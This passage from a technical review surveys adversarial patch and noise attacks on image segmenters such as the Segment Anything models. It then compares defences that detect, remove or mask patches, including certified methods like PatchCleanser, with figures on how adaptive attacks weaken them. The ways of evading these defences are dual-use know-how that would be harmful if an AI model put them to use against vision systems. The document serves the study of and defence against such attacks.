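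Kontár and Horváth reach a similar conclusion by counting the linear pieces that make up a network's function. They assume that a pixel's top class can change only between pieces, but it can also change within a piece, where two linear scores cross. Even if the limit holds, it offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one harmful output.

### Missed, merged and split objects

A patch beside the object can still affect the label by changing the mask. If the segmenter misses the banana on the table, the pipeline never runs the classifier on it, so "banana" is missing from the output. If the segmenter splits the banana, the classifier receives pieces of it and may return several labels or a wrong one.

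The attacker has the most control when a single mask covers both the object and the patch, because the cut-out then contains the patch. If a banana covers 3,000 pixels and the patch covers another 1,000, a quarter of the cut-out is patch. If the patch stays outside a badly drawn mask, the attacker can influence the label only through the mask's outline, which gives much less control than choosing the pixels inside it.

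IoU, the usual measure of mask quality, does not reflect this difference. The merged mask has an IoU of 3,000/4,000, or 0.75, with the correct one. A test that counts an attack as successful only when the IoU falls below 0.5 would count this attack as failed, even though the classifier receives the whole patch.

### Attacks on Segment Anything models

The original SAM takes a prompt, usually a point on an object or a box around it, and outlines that object. SAM 2 extends this to video and stores features from earlier frames. SAM 3 also accepts a noun phrase, such as "yellow bus", and returns a mask for every matching object.

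*Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacks the first two models with noise made separately for each picture. Noise made for point prompts often failed with boxes, so the attack targets the image features that matter most for both. The other attacks in the table below each use one pattern for all pictures. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacks SAM 2 this way, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) do the same to SAM 3.

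Every attack in the table altered the whole image digitally, and the attackers had access to the model. The third column gives the largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Study | Model | Limit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | SAM | 16 | Share of pictures with IoU below 0.5 under both prompts | 60% to 76% |
| Long and colleagues | SAM 2 | 16 | Same | 33% to 37% |
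| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | SAM 2 and 2.1 | 10 | mIoU | from above 76% to between 34% and 53% |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | SAM 3 family, text prompts, video | 10 | mIoU | from 70.2% to 4.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | SAM 3 family, text prompts, images | 10 | mIoU | from 78.4% to 4.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | SAM 3 | 8 | Average precision of masks | from 59.4% to 18.7% |

SAM 2 resisted noise better than SAM. In the 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues, an earlier attack reduced SAM's segmentation score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. Altering a single video frame also did little damage because SAM 2 could use its memory of other frames, so the researchers had to disturb consecutive frames to spoil the masks. A printed patch that stays in view would appear in every frame, so this memory might offer less protection against it.

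The type of prompt also matters. In the 2026 video tests of SAM 3, mIoU fell to 25–41% with box prompts and to 6–8% with point prompts. It fell to zero with text prompts, which were tested on a different dataset. Box prompts may be harder to attack because they give the model the object's approximate location and size. Their advantage nearly disappeared on still images, where mIoU with boxes was only 4–8%.

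SAM 3 has a possible weakness that earlier models lack. For a phrase such as "banana", it computes one presence score p for the whole picture and a separate score ℓᵢ for each candidate object. The final score is

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

where σ converts each score into a probability. Suppose two bananas have candidate probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and the presence probability is 0.98. Their final scores are 0.93 and 0.83, so both pass a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.48 and 0.43 and both bananas vanish, although their individual scores have not changed.

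An attack on the presence score can in principle remove every matching object, but the score was not an easy target by itself. When Wang and colleagues targeted only the presence score, average precision fell only to 57.3%, compared with 37.5% when they targeted only the candidates' scores and 18.7% when they targeted the combined score.

An attacker can also hide one object and leave the rest of the output normal. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, optimised noise over a grid of points in a chosen region so that SAM would fail wherever the user clicked in it. With each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255, the mIoU between the new and original masks was 1.5%. In their example, a corgi disappears while SAM still segments objects outside the region.

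### From faint noise to a printed patch

None of the results above measures how often a sticker beside an object would spoil its mask. The noise changes the object's own pixels, and a sticker cannot alter the sky or the far side of a road. But the attacks show that small changes to an image can make these models miss objects that are still plainly visible. They also reveal features and scores that a patch might target.

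A patch may change its pixels much more than the noise does. In the linear calculation for a mid-grey picture, changing every colour value by 8 steps out of 255 shifts a score about as far as turning 6% of the values fully black or white. That calculation assumes that every pixel has equal influence, but distant pixels may have less influence in real segmenters, so an attack that works with faint noise may not work with a patch of that size.

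In *Robustness of SAM*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced some of the pixel values in pictures with random noise. The original SAM still performed well when 10% to 40% of the values were replaced, but its performance fell sharply on most of the example pictures at 60% and above. This test does not measure the effect of an optimised patch, which could do more damage than random noise of the same size. Shen and colleagues mention earlier work that attacked SAM with visible local patches, but they give no results for it.

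*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes small triggers that make SAM distort a mask, erase it or produce one where no object exists. Erasure, the least successful of these attacks, still worked 90.8% of the time. But the attacker must first tamper with the model's training so that it responds to the trigger, whereas an ordinary adversarial patch has to work on an unaltered model.

### From a wrong mask to a wrong label

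For a patch that lies outside an object, a strict cut-out pipeline can lose the correct label only if the mask changes. The probability of an error caused by the patch is therefore

P(label lost) = P(mask changes) × P(label lost, given a changed mask)

If a patch changed 30% of masks and a fifth of those changes made the object lose its label, the error rate would be 6%. Attacks on Segment Anything models provide evidence about how often masks change, but their scores don't measure how often those changes make an object lose its label.

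The closest thing to an end-to-end test uses models built on SAM. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that whole-image noise made using only SAM's image encoder also disrupts models adapted from SAM for other tasks, as well as Grounded SAM, which combines SAM with a text-prompted detector. A customised version of SAM may therefore inherit its weaknesses. However, Grounded SAM's detector names an object before SAM outlines it, so this test does not show how a classifier would respond to a damaged mask.

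Saxena and colleagues' experiment on road signs gives some idea of how missing pixels affect a label. They blanked a square covering 8% of the crop and measured their small network's error rate. Squares at the border added about 3% to the error rate, while the four squares over the centre raised it to 50–59%. Without its digits, a 30 sign looks much like an 80 sign. If the sign filled the crop, a mask with such a hole would still have an IoU of 0.92, so a mask can score very well and still remove the pixels on which the classification depends.

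The same problem affected the masking defence PatchCleanser. With an ordinary ResNet-50, it guaranteed the correct label for only 4.8% of the signs. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on signs with two squares blanked, often near the centre, and the guaranteed share rose to 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy under actual patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. Similar training might help a cut-out classifier tolerate incomplete masks, but it cannot restore a digit that the mask has removed entirely.

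## Can the patch itself be segmented and removed before classification?

A segmenter can find the adversarial patch and blank it out before another model labels the picture. This restores most of the lost accuracy when the patch resembles those in the segmenter's training data, but such segmenters often miss unfamiliar patches, and an attacker who knows the defence can optimise against it. PatchCleanser hides every part of the picture in turn, so it doesn't need to find the patch. For many photographs, this provably stops any patch within a size limit from changing the label.

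Removing the patch first could also help a cut-out pipeline where it is weakest. Removal would erase a sticker beside a banana before the segmenter outlined the banana. It would also turn a sticker on a stop sign into a blank square before the classifier received the sign, but it could not restore the part of the sign that the sticker covered.

### Early filters and adaptive attacks

The first defences of this type used simple rules. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) relies on the sharp changes between neighbouring pixels that are common in patches. It computes

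x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x))

where g(x) measures how sharply the picture changes at each pixel and λ sets the strength of the filter. Pixels in very busy areas move towards black. Digital Watermarking (DW) instead looks for dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive, and masks them.

LGS and DW both worked well against attacks that didn't account for them. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) repeated the tests with an adaptive attack, which optimises the patch with knowledge of the defence. For LGS, the attack included the smoothing step when calculating the gradient. DW's masking step has no useful gradient, so the attack applied it in the forward pass but treated it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass. The table gives the accuracy of the defended ImageNet classifiers, with the patch always in a corner.

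| Defence | Patch width | Attack ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| LGS | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| DW | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| DW | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that most existing patch defences, which processed the picture before classifying it, were easy to break. They tested only two, but knew of no others that tried to detect and remove patches. A high score against an attacker who ignores the defence is therefore little evidence that it would work once its design was public.

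### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) replaced fixed rules with a trained segmenter. Its defence, SAC, processes the picture before it reaches an object detector and leaves the detector unchanged, unlike defences that train the detector to use less context. The segmenter, a U-Net neural network, gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and SAC marks the pixels above 50%.

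The U-Net trains in two stages. The researchers first attacked Faster R-CNN on 50,000 training pictures and taught the U-Net to outline the resulting patches. They then attacked the U-Net itself, looking for the patch that it would outline worst:

P̂ = arg max_P ℓ( PS(A(x, l, P)), M )

Here PS is the segmenter, A pastes patch P into picture x at location l, M is the patch's true mask, and ℓ measures the error between the predicted and true masks. The researchers know where they put the patch, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The U-Net trains on these patches and clean pictures, so it learns to recognise patches designed to evade it.

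An attacker may still make the U-Net miss part of a patch. SAC therefore adds a shape completion step, which assumes the patch is a square of known size. Suppose the patch measures 10 by 10 pixels and the designer allows errors of up to 30% of its area, or 30 pixels. If the U-Net finds 80 of the 100 patch pixels and wrongly marks 5 others, it makes 25 errors. SAC compares the U-Net's output with every possible 10 by 10 square and blanks each one that differs from it by at most 30 pixels. These include the true square, so the whole patch is removed.

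The guarantee requires SAC to blank some pixels outside the patch. Even if the U-Net outlined the patch perfectly, the squares one pixel up, down, left and right would also qualify, with 20 errors each, so SAC would blank 140 pixels instead of 100. In practice, SAC starts with a strict limit on errors and relaxes it until at least one square qualifies. If a wrong square qualifies first, part of the real patch may stay visible.

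Both the second training stage and shape completion helped. Under adaptive attacks with patches 100 pixels wide on MS-COCO, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 14.4 without a defence and 18.7 with a U-Net that had only completed the first stage. The second stage, which trained the U-Net against its own attacks, raised mAP to 40.5, and shape completion raised it to 44.0.

Liu and colleagues did not give SAC the exact patch size in these tests, but it tried five sizes, which included the size of every square test patch. They also tested circles, triangles and other shapes with the same number of pixels. For these, they blanked every pixel that either the U-Net or shape completion had marked. They report that SAC remained robust to these shapes, although its guarantee does not cover them.

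They also tested SAC on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. The test set had only 138 photographs, and SAC reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the attacker's chosen object at the patch's location, so this test does not measure whether SAC prevents errors elsewhere in the scene.

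### PatchZero

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar defence for classifiers, detectors and video models. It fills the patch with the dataset's average colour instead of black, and widens the mask by a few pixels because the segmenter sometimes misses the patch's border. The segmenter is a PSPNet, which was very vulnerable to patches in Nesti and colleagues' street scenes.

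PatchZero's training also has two stages. The segmenter first learns from patches that target only the classifier or detector. Once it finds these reliably, Xu and colleagues switch to patches that target the whole system and make new ones at every training step. The hard decision between "patch" and "not patch" blocks the gradient, so they use a smooth curve in its place when calculating the gradient. They found that the segmenter became robust after some rounds, though they acknowledge that the attacker might be expected to win by moving last.

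The table compares SAC and PatchZero. The attacks, Masked PGD and Masked AutoPGD, repeatedly adjust the patch's pixels in small signed gradient steps, and AutoPGD also adjusts the step size. The ImageNet figures are accuracy, and the others are average precision as each study defines it.

| Defence and test | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended | Adaptively attacked, defended |
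|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, MS-COCO | 49.0 | 49.0 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| SAC, xView aerial pictures | 27.2 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, PGD | 81.6 | 81.5 | 14.4 | 75.6 | 55.5 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, AutoPGD | 81.6 | 81.5 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| PatchZero, PASCAL VOC, PGD | 49.2 | 48.4 | 6.5 | 41.5 | 35.1 |

Neither defence reduces performance much on clean images. Adaptive attacks lowered SAC's score by only about one point, whereas PGD lowered PatchZero's by 20 points on ImageNet. SAC may be more robust, but the attack on it may also have been weaker. Liu and colleagues passed the gradient unchanged through SAC's hard decisions, whereas Xu and colleagues used a smooth curve, which they believe gives the attacker better guidance. Nobody appears to have run both attacks on both defences. Liu and colleagues did try several adaptive attacks on shape completion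 and reported the most damaging one.

On ImageNet, a perfect patch mask would have kept accuracy above 81%, so nearly all of PatchZero's losses come from imperfect segmentation. On PASCAL VOC, with patches 120 pixels wide, even a perfect mask gave a score of only 43.0, because the patches covered parts of objects. Xu and colleagues limited the PASCAL VOC patches to changes of at most 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a sticker with unrestricted colours might do more damage.

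Missing even a few patch pixels can affect classification. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial pictures, the segmenter found 99.8% of the patch pixels under ordinary AutoPGD and 98.8% under the adaptive version, while classification accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. Xu and colleagues observed that missed pixels, especially at the patch's border, can affect the label. In another failure, the segmenter missed an entire patch because the patch's texture resembled the background.

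### Missed patches and false alarms

Detection scores can hide mistakes in finding the patch. If a defence blanks a pedestrian's face, the detector may still find the pedestrian, leaving mAP unchanged. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives Matter*, therefore measured the masks directly. They count a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it, and a picture as a false alarm if the wrongly marked pixels exceed 10% of the correctly marked ones.

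Jing and colleagues compared four earlier methods with their own, SATED, on pictures of people carrying various patches. Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of disorder in pixel values. NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and looks for areas it rebuilds badly. PAD looks for areas that differ from their surroundings. The table gives results for two patches that look like ordinary pictures, which they call "Flower" and "Ivysaur".

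| Defence | Flower: patches found | Flower: pictures with false alarms | Ivysaur: patches found | Ivysaur: pictures with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 87.5% | 56.5% | 88.2% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 99.7% | 65.2% | 99.7% |
| SATED | 84.8% | 1.0% | 64.7% | 4.9% |

SAC almost never found these patches, probably because its training patches looked like coloured noise. NutNet found many more, but it also marked other parts of nearly every picture. On the flower pictures, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 79.7 without a defence, 72.8 with NutNet and 87.0 with PAD. PAD improved the score despite false alarms on most pictures, which supports Jing and colleagues' argument that mAP is not enough.

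SATED uses three large pretrained models and needs no training on patches. A multimodal language model first uses a written description of patches to scan the picture for candidates. It then checks whether each candidate belongs in the scene. For example, a flower probably belongs in a garden bed but not floating over a pedestrian's chest. SAM 2 then outlines the confirmed patches, and an image generator fills them in to match their surroundings.

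This reduced false alarms considerably, and Faster R-CNN's mAP on the flower pictures rose to 95.0. SATED still missed about 15% of the flower patches and 35% of the Ivysaur ones. On the APRICOT photographs, it lowered the attack success rate to 2.25%, about the same as SAC's rate. SAC had trained on other APRICOT patches.

The adaptive test is the weak point. Jing and colleagues write only that an attack they designed against SATED had "almost no attack effect", without describing the attack or giving a score. The experiments with written instructions on objects showed that multimodal models can themselves be attacked, so this claim needs much more evidence.

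*Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) addresses false alarms differently, by first checking whether an image contains a patch. It takes features from an early layer of the attacked network and marks the cells whose values exceed each of several thresholds. For each threshold, it records how many cells are marked, how many clusters they form, and how spread out the clusters are. A small network uses these numbers to estimate whether there is a patch.

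If the estimate is low, Saliuitl returns the original output. Otherwise, it fills in the areas with the strongest features, reruns the model, and repeats these steps with lower thresholds. A classifier's answer changes as soon as a new label appears, while a detector adds any new objects it finds to its list. The process also stops if the filled area becomes too large.

Saliuitl does not assume a particular number or shape of patches, which matters because several small patches can do more damage than one large one. *Saliuitl* reports that a single 32 by 32 pixel patch fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier on 90% of pictures, while two patches with the same total area fooled it on 94% and four on 99%. *SpaNN*, an earlier attack detector from the same laboratory, already used an amount of computation that did not depend on the number of patches.

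Victorica and colleagues report that Saliuitl restores more predictions than earlier methods at the same rate of lost predictions, which are correct answers that the defence itself spoils. This is fairer than comparing recovery alone, since a method could remove many patches by blanking half of every picture. They also report that Saliuitl is robust to adaptive white-box attacks, which they tested with new patches optimised under different limits on visibility. Their main tests on detectors used a ready-made patch at the centre of an object. Without a defence, that patch hid objects in only 23% to 29% of cases, so those tests did not cover stronger attacks.

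All these methods also rely on the patch covering a limited area. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, researchers had evaluated earlier defences against physical attacks only on patches. An adversarial texture can cover a whole garment, and blanking the garment would remove much of the person from the image.

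### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removes the patch without locating it. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it lies. The classifier labels the image once under each mask, so at least one label must be free of the patch's influence, but it is difficult to tell which.

If an image is a strip of nine pixels and the patch is two pixels long, four masks are enough: A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, C covers 5 to 7, and D covers 7 to 9. Neighbouring masks share a pixel, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is. In general, masks that start s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1 pixels long to cover every patch of length p. Here p and s are both 2, so the masks must be at least 3 pixels long.

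Suppose the strip shows a banana and the patch lies on pixels 5 and 6, so only C covers it completely. The attacker has designed the patch so that the classifier returns "toaster" with A or D in place and "lemon" with B, which hides half of the patch. With C, it returns "banana". "Toaster" has the most votes, so a simple majority vote would give the wrong answer.

PatchCleanser therefore runs a second round for every mask whose label differs from the majority. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the four masks in turn.

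| First mask | Its label | With A added | With B added | With C added | With D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | lemon | toaster | lemon | banana | lemon |
| C | banana | banana | banana | banana | banana |

PatchCleanser discards "lemon" because the labels for B differ, and returns "banana" because the labels for C are all the same. If no label had passed this test, it would have returned the majority label from the first round. If all the first-round labels had been the same label, it would have returned that label without a second round.

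### Why the label is safe

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Once a mask covers the patch, the masked picture is identical to the clean picture with the same masks, so the classifier returns the correct label whatever the attacker put in the patch.

Now take the three ways in which PatchCleanser can return a label:

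- If all first-round labels agree, they must be correct, because one of the masks covered the patch.
- If a label passes the second round, it must be correct, because one of the added masks covered the patch and all the labels agree with that one.
- If PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label, that label must be correct too. Otherwise the mask that covers the patch would have produced the correct label in the minority, and this label would have passed the second round.

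The argument does not depend on the patch's colours or on how much the attacker knows. It also covers patches on the object, provided the classifier can still recognise what remains. Researchers can check the condition only on clean pictures with known labels, so the certified share describes performance on a test set and does not certify each new photograph.

### Accuracy, assumptions and cost

Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid on ImageNet images 224 pixels square. For a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, the spacing rule gives masks 64 pixels wide. Each mask hides 8% of the image, and two together can hide 16%.

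With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence, and its certified accuracy was 62.1%. PatchGuard, which relied on a classifier with small receptive fields, had reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 66.4% for patches covering 1% of the picture, 59.0% for 3%, and still 20.5% for a quarter of the picture.

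The designer must assume a maximum patch size, and the guarantee fails if the real patch is larger than the masks allow for. Overestimating it is safer. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed, although certified accuracy fell.

The main results also assume a single square patch. A long, thin patch with the same area could extend beyond a square mask. Combining masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. To handle two patches, the first round must use pairs of masks and the proof must check groups of four. With 36 masks, the first round alone would grow from 36 pictures to 630.

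Running the classifier many times is slow even with one patch. The version with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds per picture. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 took 8 minutes, PatchZero 12 and PatchCleanser 758.

Later work includes Jacob and colleagues' multi-label version, Saxena and colleagues' training for road signs, and PatchCURE (2024), a successor from Xiang's group that aims to improve computing efficiency as well as accuracy and robustness.

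PatchCleanser's guarantee replaced one from Chiang and colleagues, who developed the first certified defence against patches after breaking LGS and DW. Their method lets every pixel under a possible patch take any value from black to white, then calculates the range of values each layer could produce. If the correct class scores highest throughout the final range, the patch cannot change the label. The method requires special training and works only on small networks and images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels square, it certified 30.8% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the area, while PatchCleanser later certified 89.1%.

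### Guarantees for segmentation maps

PatchCleanser can ignore whatever a mask hides because it needs only one label for the whole picture, but a segmentation model must also label the hidden pixels. In *Certified Defences against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) solved this with inpainting, using a separate network to fill in each masked area from what is still visible. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, then runs any segmentation model on the completed pictures and compares the labels at each pixel to provide two guarantees.

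Certified detection ensures that an attack cannot change a certified pixel's label without raising an alarm. The method creates versions of the image by masking vertical columns and filling in the hidden areas, with at least one mask covering the patch wherever it lies. A pixel is certified if its label, say "road", is the same in the ordinary output and in every filled-in version of the clean image. If a patch changes the ordinary output there to "pavement", the pixel is still "road" in the version where a mask hides the patch, and the disagreement triggers the alarm.

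Certified recovery ensures that the label stays correct, which requires much heavier masking. Yatsura and colleagues divide the picture into columns as wide as the patch and make five masked versions, with each column visible in only one. Each version therefore shows about a fifth of the picture, and an inpainting network fills in the rest. A patch can touch at most two columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If all five versions give a pixel the same label in the clean picture, at least three will still do so after the attack, so the majority label cannot change.

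The table gives results on ADE20K with BEiT-B, a segmentation transformer. The certified share counts only pixels whose labels are also correct.

| Guarantee | Largest patch | Pixels certified | mIoU on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% of the picture | 63.6% | 53.1 |
| Recovery | 0.5% of the picture | 46.2% | 24.9 |

Detection leaves the ordinary output unchanged, so it doesn't lower mIoU. However, on clean images it raises an alarm for about 20% of correctly labelled pixels. Someone must decide how a robot or car should respond to these alarms, and an attacker can also trigger them deliberately. Recovery avoids alarms but cuts mIoU by more than half.

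The guarantees mostly cover large areas. With detection, the certified share of each class's true pixels averaged 57.3% for classes that usually fill much of the picture, such as road, sky and buildings, but 32.6% over all classes. With recovery, the averages were 41.3% and 13.0%. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can completely cover a small object, which no method can then recover from the picture.

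A cut-out pipeline could guarantee that an object's mask stays the same only if every pixel that determines its outline were certified. A high share of certified pixels doesn't ensure this, and small changes in inpainting are most likely to cause disagreement at the outline. Demasked Smoothing does not measure how many whole objects meet that standard.

Certification is also slow. For the 2,000 ADE20K validation images, it took five V100 GPUs 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 seconds of GPU time per image. A cut-out pipeline would then need more time to classify the objects.
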